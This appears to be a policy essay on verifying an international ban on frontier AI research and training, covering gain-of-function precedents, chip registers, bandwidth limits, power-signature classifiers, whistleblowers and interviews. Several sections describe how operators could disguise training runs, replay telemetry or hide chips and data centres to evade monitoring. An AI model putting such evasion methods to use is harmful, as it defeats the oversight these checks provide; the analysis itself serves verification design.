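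A second review removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous papers that the first one caught. It helps less than the table suggests if the second group of reviewers makes the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when both lack the same information.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged paper. If a specialist spends two days on each, 5,000 papers take 10,000 working days, or about 45 people working full time. A government could afford that, although it would be competing with AI companies for the same people. If each project has to stop for three months, the false alarms delay harmless research by a total of about 1,250 years annually. If the regulator bans whatever the reviewers flag, it stops more than a hundred harmless projects for every dangerous one. False alarms are therefore a much stronger argument against automatic bans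 than against further review.

Missing five papers may be tolerable or disastrous, depending on what they contain. If the danger builds slowly through many small improvements, catching 90 per cent of the dangerous papers would help a lot. If a single paper could make superintelligence possible on a few chips, missing it could make the whole system fail. Reviewing papers after publication would also be too late, so a real system would have to judge research proposals, which contain less information.

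### The precedent of gain-of-function research

American rules on dangerous biological research are the closest precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, "gain of function" can mean any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The term became controversial in 2011 because of two government-funded projects that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Since then, policies have used the term more narrowly, for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

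In 2014 the Obama administration imposed a broad rule, pausing funding for such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS (Reason, 2025). Under a review framework introduced in 2017, funding agencies had to refer a proposal to the health department if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, found that this phrase allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*), so the department could not be sure that it was seeing all the risky proposals.

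A 2022 experiment at Boston University shows how hard it is to apply such a test even after the results are known. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID virus. The hybrid was less lethal to mice than the original virus (Genetic Literacy Project, *COVID research transparency*, 2022), but newspapers reported that the researchers had made a deadly new strain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rebuked the university for not asking permission. The hybrid was also more lethal than Omicron, so whether the experiment enhanced a virus depends on which parent it is compared with. AI regulators would face a similar question, because a new method may beat last year's public models without matching a company's existing private ones.

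The Biden administration replaced the framework in 2024. The new rules covered more experiments than the old ones but fewer than the administration had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new policy deserved an A minus because it was clearer and more specific.

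That policy lasted about a year. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which he defined by a list of outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or resistant to treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the list resembled earlier ones, but that it was unclear whether the old distinctions between types of research still applied. Experts called the order's wording vague and too broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while Lipsitch cautiously supported it.

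Agencies had to apply the order before they had a detailed policy. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for dangerous projects in certain foreign countries and suspend others. It gave all grant recipients until the end of the month to check their own work for anything that met the definition. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. The agency's leaders said the staff had made this assessment "inappropriately" and told them to submit the full list for a pause, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

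Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 grants for work on the disease among those suspended. Twelve of these fell under a clause that covers resistance to treatment. A tuberculosis strain with new drug resistance can be dangerous, but scientists also routinely breed resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works. An NIH official flagged a further 172 grants, not all of them on tuberculosis. The American Society for Microbiology wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included work "long recognized as essential to public health" (ASM, 2025). These groups have an interest in the funding. Still, the tuberculosis grants look like the false alarms one would expect from a broad definition and a tight deadline.

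### The policy of July 2026

The White House missed its 2025 deadline for a permanent policy and finally approved one in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes:

- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- creating resistance to treatment, or helping the agent evade detection;
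- making it more stable or transmissible, or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The same seven outcomes define both the research that the government will not fund and the research that it may fund after a review. The two categories differ in how likely those outcomes are. A project is "dangerous" if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes. It is "potentially" dangerous if experts expect that it could lead to one with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for any of these phrases. Article VIII has the same weakness, since the terms that are hardest to apply are also about degree.

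Scientists have to state in writing whether their project is potentially dangerous. An independent panel aims to review the potentially dangerous projects within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognise and report that her work has become dangerous can lose her funding and be barred from more for up to five years. Audits are a sensible way to find missed cases, and Article VIII has nothing quite like them. But the penalty gives scientists a reason to report anything doubtful, which will add to the false alarms.

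The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Lipsitch thinks its effects could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are broad and that stopping the work would hinder the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged stayed paused until it could set its own detailed requirements.

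After more than a decade, nobody can say how often these systems make mistakes. The suspended grants give a rough idea of the false alarms. Much less is known about dangerous projects that got through, partly because the health department does not consistently disclose how many projects involve such pathogens or how it weighs their risks, as GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found. People still dispute whether a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which would make it the most harmful failure of this kind. The benefits of the research are also uncertain. GAO concluded that it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how much practical development it has directly led to.

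AI research would be harder to regulate than biology in several ways. Biologists usually work with a known organism and can often guess what a change will do from the effects of similar changes. AI researchers have no comparable list of agents. The American policy also binds only institutions that take federal money, while private companies do most of the leading AI work. Purely computational research is the part of biology that looks most like AI research, and the policy does not prohibit it, even to design new pathogens, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved.

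### Restricting whole classes of research

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that a regulator can restrict a whole class of research as too dangerous without predicting each result. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, defends the American policy on similar grounds. He welcomes its review of grey areas because no set of lists can cover everything that biology may produce. He also notes that most of the policy's seven categories appeared in a 2004 report. People have therefore agreed fairly well for two decades about which kinds of experiment deserve attention, even though they still disagree about how much risk is too much.

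Scher and colleagues give two older precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thought of it, unless officials released it, so they did not have to judge whether each new idea was harmful. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain genetic experiments, including ones that copied genes for toxins. They could recognise these experiments from the ingredients, without waiting for the outcome.

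For AI, the regulator could use similar proxies, features that are easy to check and tend to go with danger. For example, it could restrict all work on training methods for general-purpose models, or all experiments above a certain size. The draft already includes one such proxy, a list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs. An inspector only has to check whether a method is on the list. A list written in early 2017 would have kept the transformer out of those runs without anyone having to foresee ChatGPT.

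This answers the claim that identification is impossible, but the list would have excluded every new method, not just Facebook's network. In the illustration, prohibiting the high-risk field catches more dangerous papers than reviewing it does, but it stops 49 harmless papers for each dangerous one. Scher and colleagues accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI" and hope that it will do negligible damage elsewhere. American rules on cryptography give reason to doubt that. The government treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996, which held back private use of methods that now protect ordinary payments and messages. A ban on publishing or teaching a whole class of research would also raise free-speech problems.

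Proxies also miss some relevant research. The earlier draft does not cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting (choosing the words given to a model). In 2022, researchers at Google found that large models solved many more mathematics problems if the prompt included examples worked out step by step. The draft's rule would have allowed this research, which was an early sign of what reasoning models would do. A regulator can respond by changing what the rule covers, and the earlier draft would let the head of the treaty's agency do so immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. Researchers would then have to keep checking whether their work was still legal.

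A broad rule would do the most harm to safety research. It would cover learning from human feedback, for example, because that is a way of training general-purpose models. If the regulator exempted safety research, it would have to decide which projects qualify, which is the kind of judgement the broad rule was meant to avoid. The draft's "controlled" class would partly solve this by letting scientists continue such work under supervision. Fewer useful projects would stop, and the regulator could wait for some results before deciding. But if a method proved dangerous, the researchers would already know how it works, and the regulator could only try to stop them from using or sharing it.

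## Can limits on large-scale AI training be verified?

An inspector can check a limit on training by counting chips, measuring electricity use and comparing the results with what the operator declared. This does not require predicting where a research idea will lead.

Three reports examine how governments that distrust each other could verify limits on AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each method would take to develop. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for MIRI, and Scher is also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for several independent ways to catch the same violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, analyses several kinds of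 agreement and how governments might verify them.

### Why large training runs are the easier target

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that produce the leading ones. Those plants depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Large runs also use a lot of electricity. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they would draw about 22 megawatts, roughly what 18,000 American homes use. Baker and colleagues prefer to count compute rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and code takes up almost no space.

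How easily limits can be verified depends on what counts as large-scale training. Baker and colleagues use the term for runs on thousands of high-end chips over several months. At 40 per cent of top speed, 3,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. One thousand H100s would reach the cap in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, in 29 days while using about as much power as 1,200 homes. Under the draft, inspectors would therefore have to find runs about a tenth the size of those Baker and colleagues have in mind.

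### Counting chips as they are made

Verification would start at the chip factories. Inspectors would use serial numbers, transfer documents and cameras to record every new AI chip and follow it through assembly, delivery and resale until it is destroyed. The technology for this exists, but the countries that host the factories would have to let the inspectors in.

Nobody would have to look at every chip. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who picks *n* chips at random and asks to see them finds at least one missing with probability

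1 − 0.999ⁿ,

so about 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance. If only 100 chips are missing, she needs about 30,000 checks. The method fails if the operator can borrow chips from another site before she arrives, which is why serial numbers have to be hard to copy.

The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Americans watched a factory at Votkinsk, where they could measure and X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a hand, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to search much smaller parcels. However, a smuggler would need hundreds of chips to train anything important, whereas hiding even one missile was a serious violation.

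An undeclared chip factory would defeat this system. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking lithography machines would probably prevent secret chip production for years. They are less confident that it would do so if very capable AI helped someone find another way to make chips.

### Finding the chips already sold

Counting only new chips would miss those already in use, and no government has a central register of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Inspectors could start from owners' declarations and manufacturers' sales records, then visit the data centres to count the chips.

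Even a very good count might miss enough chips to be dangerous. Suppose that the world has five million H100-equivalents and that inspectors find 99 per cent of them. If one state had all the missing 50,000, it could pass the draft's limit in 14 hours and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. To leave fewer than 1,000 missing, inspectors would have to find more than 99.98 per cent. One state having all the missing chips is the worst case, since many would be broken or scattered among owners with nothing to hide. The number missing would also shrink as old chips wore out, provided that no new ones went missing, so the first few years of an agreement would be the hardest to verify.

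Servers could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a unique secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Timings from several servers can narrow the location to a region. However, anyone who extracts the key can use it to reply from a different computer, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a powerful state.

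For existing chips, they suggest adding a secure processor inside a tamper-proof case. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installing it requires access to the chip, so it would help inspectors track chips they have already found, but not find the others.

### Declaring and guarding the sites

To verify limits on AI training, governments would list their AI data centres, with the number of chips in each, and inspectors would check the list. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked in a similar way. Under the 1991 START treaty and its successor, New START, the two governments exchanged data on their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers every six months. New START also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Russia suspended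 its participation that February. An exchange of this kind can show that a government is complying, but the government can stop it at any time.

Cameras and seals would show whether anybody had moved the chips between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than a thousand cameras and checks roughly 20,000 seals a year. Inspectors can see whether somebody has broken a seal, though it does not keep anybody out. IAEA inspectors also compare buildings with their declared designs, sometimes during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres to rule out hidden rooms. Krawec (2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looking for lessons AI inspectors could use.

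The IAEA has also decided how much missing material matters. It plans its inspections around the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and aims to detect the loss within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. AI has no agreed equivalent. Under the MIRI draft, the corresponding amount would be the computing that about 1,000 H100 chips can do in a month, and it would fall as algorithms improved.

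### Limiting the network

The draft lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors must also distinguish training from inference. In training, a model processes a batch of data, then the computer calculates how each parameter should change and updates it. Inference involves only the first step. In a large training run, thousands of chips must also exchange results before each update.

Scher and Thiergart's favourite near-term method would slow that exchange. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside. An outside connection of one megabyte per second could carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second. But if several pods were training a model with 100 billion parameters together, each exchange would involve about 200 gigabytes and take more than two days, whereas chips in ordinary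 training make an exchange every few seconds.

The inspectors would need cameras and standard network equipment but no access to the operator's code. The bandwidth limit would interfere with some legitimate work, because images and video need much more bandwidth than text. It also would not stop a pod from training a model on its own. A pod of 128 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, though it would need more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶. Bandwidth limits of this size could therefore block frontier training but could not enforce MIRI's much lower cap without other checks.

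### Measuring the power

Training and inference also draw power differently. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the whole data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference power use varies more irregularly, as users' requests arrive. Three studies from 2026 tested whether inspectors could use such differences to recognise training.

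| Test | Evidence | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% of runs classified correctly; 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% classified correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | 1,610 recordings from one H200 chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
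| Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power use of a whole data centre | At least 96% caught in five minutes; 1% false alarms | As few as 27% caught in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to recognise AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Over five rounds, they invented ways to fool the classifier and then improved it, ending with 20 families of disguise. They tested it on each family after leaving that family out of its training data, and it still recognised more than 90 per cent of cases in 15 of the 20. But the operator's own software reports the readings, and an operator who controls that software could replay old readings from a permitted job. The method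 therefore needs chips that prevent this.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables and taking ten million readings a second for five seconds. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which made it 28 to 69 per cent slower. The hardest to detect made small updates to a few parameters between long stretches of inference. Their models had at most 21 billion parameters and ran on a single chip, so the results may not apply to a large cluster. Monitoring every AI chip this way would also require installing millions of probes.

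Kimpson and colleagues propose detecting training with a single power meter for a whole data centre, read at least twice a second. Their method, adapted from sonar, follows the rhythm of training even when it drifts. Of eight ways to hide training, only large variations in the amount of work between updates prevented detection. In their small experiments, a model trained this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality. At that rate, a forbidden run that takes 1,000 chips one month would take them roughly two to three and a half months. However, the power data came from a simulation, and in a real data centre other jobs with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

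These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought disguising training might slow it by about 20 per cent. But they also wanted verification to make a forbidden run at least a hundred times slower, and a government willing to spend billions could easily afford two or three times as much compute. Power meters are therefore more useful for deciding which sites to inspect than for proving that a government has complied.

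That use depends on the number of false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test raises one false alarm per thousand days of monitoring, so a thousand data centres would produce about one a day, which inspectors could follow up. If inspectors applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to a million inference chips once a day, it would wrongly flag 31,000 of them each day at a false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent. With a stricter threshold, inspectors would get fewer false alarms but miss more training.

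### Re-running declared work

A third method checks the operator's own records of a training run. During the run, the operator records the data and settings and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. An inspector chooses some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each one on other chips, and compares the result with what the operator recorded. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals are false, checking 60 intervals gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

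This would reveal much more than a power meter does, including what data went into the model, but the operator would have to hand over some of its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a small cluster that both governments guard. The inspecting government would supply and secure the chips, while the inspected one would control everything that leaves the building. Nobody has built such a cluster for this purpose. Researchers also still need ways to detect records that an operator has faked to pass the test without doing the training.

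Inspectors would then add up the work they had confirmed and check how much computing time was unaccounted for. Even a small gap could hide a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and 1 per cent of that is enough for a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Operators could also hide runs by overstating the computation used in legitimate training. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and in Scher and Thiergart's example, this raises the computation for a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who falsely claimed to repeat calculations could use the difference for five forbidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

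The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model spends much of its training time generating answers, which is inference. This pattern resembles the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two kinds of work may grow harder to tell apart and notes that nobody has a full plan for governing inference.

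### Searching for undeclared sites

All of this applies to chips that inspectors know about. To find others, governments would rely on their intelligence services, satellite images and data about electricity grids. Arms-control specialists call such methods "national technical means", and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reports that they require the suspected country to grant little or no access. Governments could use them immediately. But satellites cannot easily tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and the world has tens of thousands of them. Inspectors may also depend on tips from insiders.

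A government could also hide a data centre underground or under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats the underwater option as an open question and studies whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a site. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built an underwater data centre, so a government that hired one of them would create more potential informants.

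Decentralised training, in which small clusters in different places train one model together, makes the search harder. Ordinary methods need constant fast communication, but in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a method called DiLoCo matched ordinary training in small-scale tests while communicating about 500 times less. A year later the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on clusters spread over three continents. That run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, far below MIRI's cap, but it showed that training does not have to take place in one building.

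Five sites with 200 H100s each would have enough computing power to pass the cap in about a month, if slow connections between them did not waste much of it. Each site would use about as much electricity as 230 homes. Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only hundreds of chips, and that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for buildings. A chip register works equally well whether the missing chips are in one place or fifty. It would fail if people could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary home computers, because no proposed register covers those.

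The same advances weaken bandwidth limits. With DiLoCo's 500-fold reduction in communication, the two-day exchange in the example above would average less than seven minutes per training step. That is still far too slow to be useful, but compressing the data could shorten it much further.

### How close the methods are to use

Scher and Thiergart's estimates of feasibility and development time date from November 2024 and assume strong political support. A "high" feasibility rating means they think a method can probably be made to work, regardless of how much it would prove.

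| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Less than 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Less than 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits | High | Less than 1 year |
| Monitoring of data-centre gates | High | Less than 2 years |
| Recognising approved jobs by their power and network use | High | Less than 2 years |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | High | 2–4 years |
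| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor each chip's work | Medium | 2–5 years |

The estimated times run from the start of serious work, and much of that work has barely begun. In April 2026, 17 months after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the best-known design for secure processors as at an early stage. The shortage of verification researchers that the Institute for Progress found helps explain the slow pace.

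Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think these three could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

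If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a cheat would escape all of them once in 64 attempts. Real failures would be less independent. For example, a state that hid its chips from the register would also keep them away from every power meter and network device. Baker and colleagues also write that a system is only as strong as the weakest of its tasks. A government that can easily hide a data centre has no reason to disguise training in a declared one.

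A report by Harack and colleagues covers five families of possible agreements, according to its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that their conclusions would be more robust, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a notice from IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report. Harack (2026) later argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing governments or companies to reveal their secrets.

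The MIRI and RAND reports both find that governments could probably verify limits on large-scale training if they wanted to and allowed enough access, and that they should combine several methods because each has gaps. The reports differ on what to do first. Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors, cameras and network limits to make up for missing technology, while Baker and colleagues put more weight on whistleblowers and intelligence until the technical methods are ready. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues starts from a similar view of the problem, but Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, helped write it, so the agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than agreement among separate studies would be.

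### Security flaws in the chips

Monitoring built into the chips would be the most precise method, because the chips could keep signed records of everything they did. But the inspecting government would have to trust a chip that the inspected government owns and may have helped to make. Baker and colleagues are sceptical, citing Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after the chips leave the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

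Separate monitoring devices avoid part of this problem. They can be simple, both governments can examine the design, and a faulty one is cheap to replace. But they show what a chip is doing only indirectly, through its power use or network traffic, so they are less precise. That may be acceptable for an agreement that covers only the largest training runs, but with a cap as low as MIRI's, governments would probably need better chips eventually.

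### Military sites

Governments will be least willing to admit inspectors to sites where they run military or intelligence systems. Arms control offers a partial model. During New START inspections, the host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors could likewise count the chips in a military data centre, install a power meter outside and check the network cables without seeing any code. Governments would find it much harder to accept the re-running of secret military work, even in a cluster that both sides guarded.

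A government might instead ask for its military sites to be exempt from the treaty. The IAEA's standard agreement similarly lets a country withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses such as submarine reactors. For AI, even a small exemption would be dangerous, because a government with 1,000 exempt H100s could carry out a training run above MIRI's limit every month.

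## Can a ban on AI research itself be verified?

A training run above the limit in MIRI's draft uses about a thousand chips for a month, and inspectors can at least look for the chips. But a better training method may begin as a few lines of code that one person tests on a single server. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 methods governments could use to detect such work under a ban, and leaves others to decide which research the ban should cover.

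### Article IX and the people it would watch

Article IX of MIRI's draft deals with the question briefly. It would require every member state to have an agency that knows the researchers working close to the prohibited areas, explains the boundaries to them and punishes those who cross them. The agency would also run a secure service through which a scientist who came across a dangerous method by accident could report it without publishing it.

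American and Chinese officials would check on other countries and on each other. They could interview people who used to do prohibited research or now do similar work, keep track of where those people work, and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI laboratories. The earlier treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website also provided for tracking researchers' "whereabouts", but the newer draft does not.

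These measures are practical only if they need to cover few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' papers and announcements, then allowed for companies that publish no such list. Perhaps a few hundred of these people are critical to building the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions more know the basics of the technology.

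If an interview team sees two people a day for 200 days a year, 13 teams could interview all 5,000 company researchers every year, and 175 teams could interview everyone who attends the conferences. Interviewing a million people would take 2,500 teams. The plan therefore looks feasible as long as important discoveries come from people the authorities already know about. It would be much less useful against an unknown graduate student with a new approach to AI.

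The draft also suggests funding other work for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a ban. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar programme for AI researchers would also give the authorities an ordinary reason to know where they worked.

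### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project, as the United States did to build the first atomic bombs, with tight security and hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has great expertise but generally obeys the law. A rogue academic or small group might continue the research out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

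A known company can let inspectors in, so the main difficulty is seeing enough of its work. Inspectors must first detect secret projects and research by rogue academics. Scher sorts his 28 methods by what they target.

| Target | Methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small, loyal group gives little away |
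| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Work done outside the organisation escapes |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what AI models are asked to do | Hidden chips escape |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research secret, protecting algorithms and data | Determined governments can steal them |

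Five of the 28 methods are not verification in the usual sense. In one, world leaders would declare that taking part in a secret AI project is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. Scher ranks the methods by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks, and does not estimate how often any would catch a violation.

A ban would reduce research even without verification, because most scientists and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, an efficiency gain that now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years, and imperfect verification might be good enough. But the people who carried on would not be a random sample, and might include the best-funded government project in the world.

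### Whistleblowers

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. He would offer them anonymity, money, and asylum for themselves and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A simple calculation shows why such reports could be effective. If each of *n* people in a covert project independently has a yearly chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does so within *t* years is

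1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

If each person in a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40 per cent in a project of 50 people and about 5 per cent in a project of five.

| People in the project | 1% yearly chance each: within one year | Within five years | 0.1% yearly chance each: within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
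| 5 | 5% | 22% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 5% | 22% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 39% | 92% |

A large project can hardly stay secret for long if its members are even slightly inclined to talk. However, making each person ten times less likely to talk protects a project about as well as making it ten times smaller. It is also doubtful that members would decide independently whether to talk, as this reasoning assumes. A government would choose people it trusted, and one colleague's arrest might silence everyone else. The government could also tell most of the staff that their work was legal, so they would not know there was anything to report.

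Whistleblowers also need a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted internet connections do not protect someone whose employer films the room or has tampered with the computer. They suggest that employees visit a building that the inspecting government has secured. All employees would go and stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had talked.

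### Spies and interviews

Intelligence services can watch known AI companies and researchers by intercepting communications and following money, which may reveal that someone is renting chips or hiring specialists. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START barred the parties from interfering with each other's technical monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using all kinds of human sources, including spies, leaks and interviews, within a year.

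Finding unknown projects is harder. Secret nuclear programmes need uranium and large plants, but the only inputs to AI research that take up much space are chips and data centres. Some violators would reveal themselves by publishing results or organising meetings, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the scientific literature for similar clues. A well-run government project would do neither. A halt in publication can sometimes be a clue too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. A ban on publishing AI research would remove this clue, because researchers in every country would stop publishing at once.

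Intelligence services also sometimes report threats that do not exist. Scher cites a 2004 British review of how weak intelligence about Iraq's weapons came to look so strong when discussing the search for covert weapons programmes. Governments had gone to war partly because they believed Iraq had stockpiles of these weapons, but it had none. MIRI's draft allows attacks on AI facilities as a last resort, so a false alarm could do far more harm than a wasted inspection.

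In interviews, inspectors would ask researchers whether they had done prohibited work since the ban began. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent mistreatment by foreign interrogators, but this would make it harder for her to accuse her own government. Scher also suggests research into lie detection. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, but scientists have never shown that these are reliable for screening staff, so a bad result should lead only to further questions.

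Sting operations might be more effective. If the authorities sometimes posed as the organisers of a secret laboratory, a researcher who received a real offer could not be sure it was real. People selling or renting chips would face the same doubt. This would make it harder for a small group to grow, even if inspectors never found it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate and signed the treaty, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

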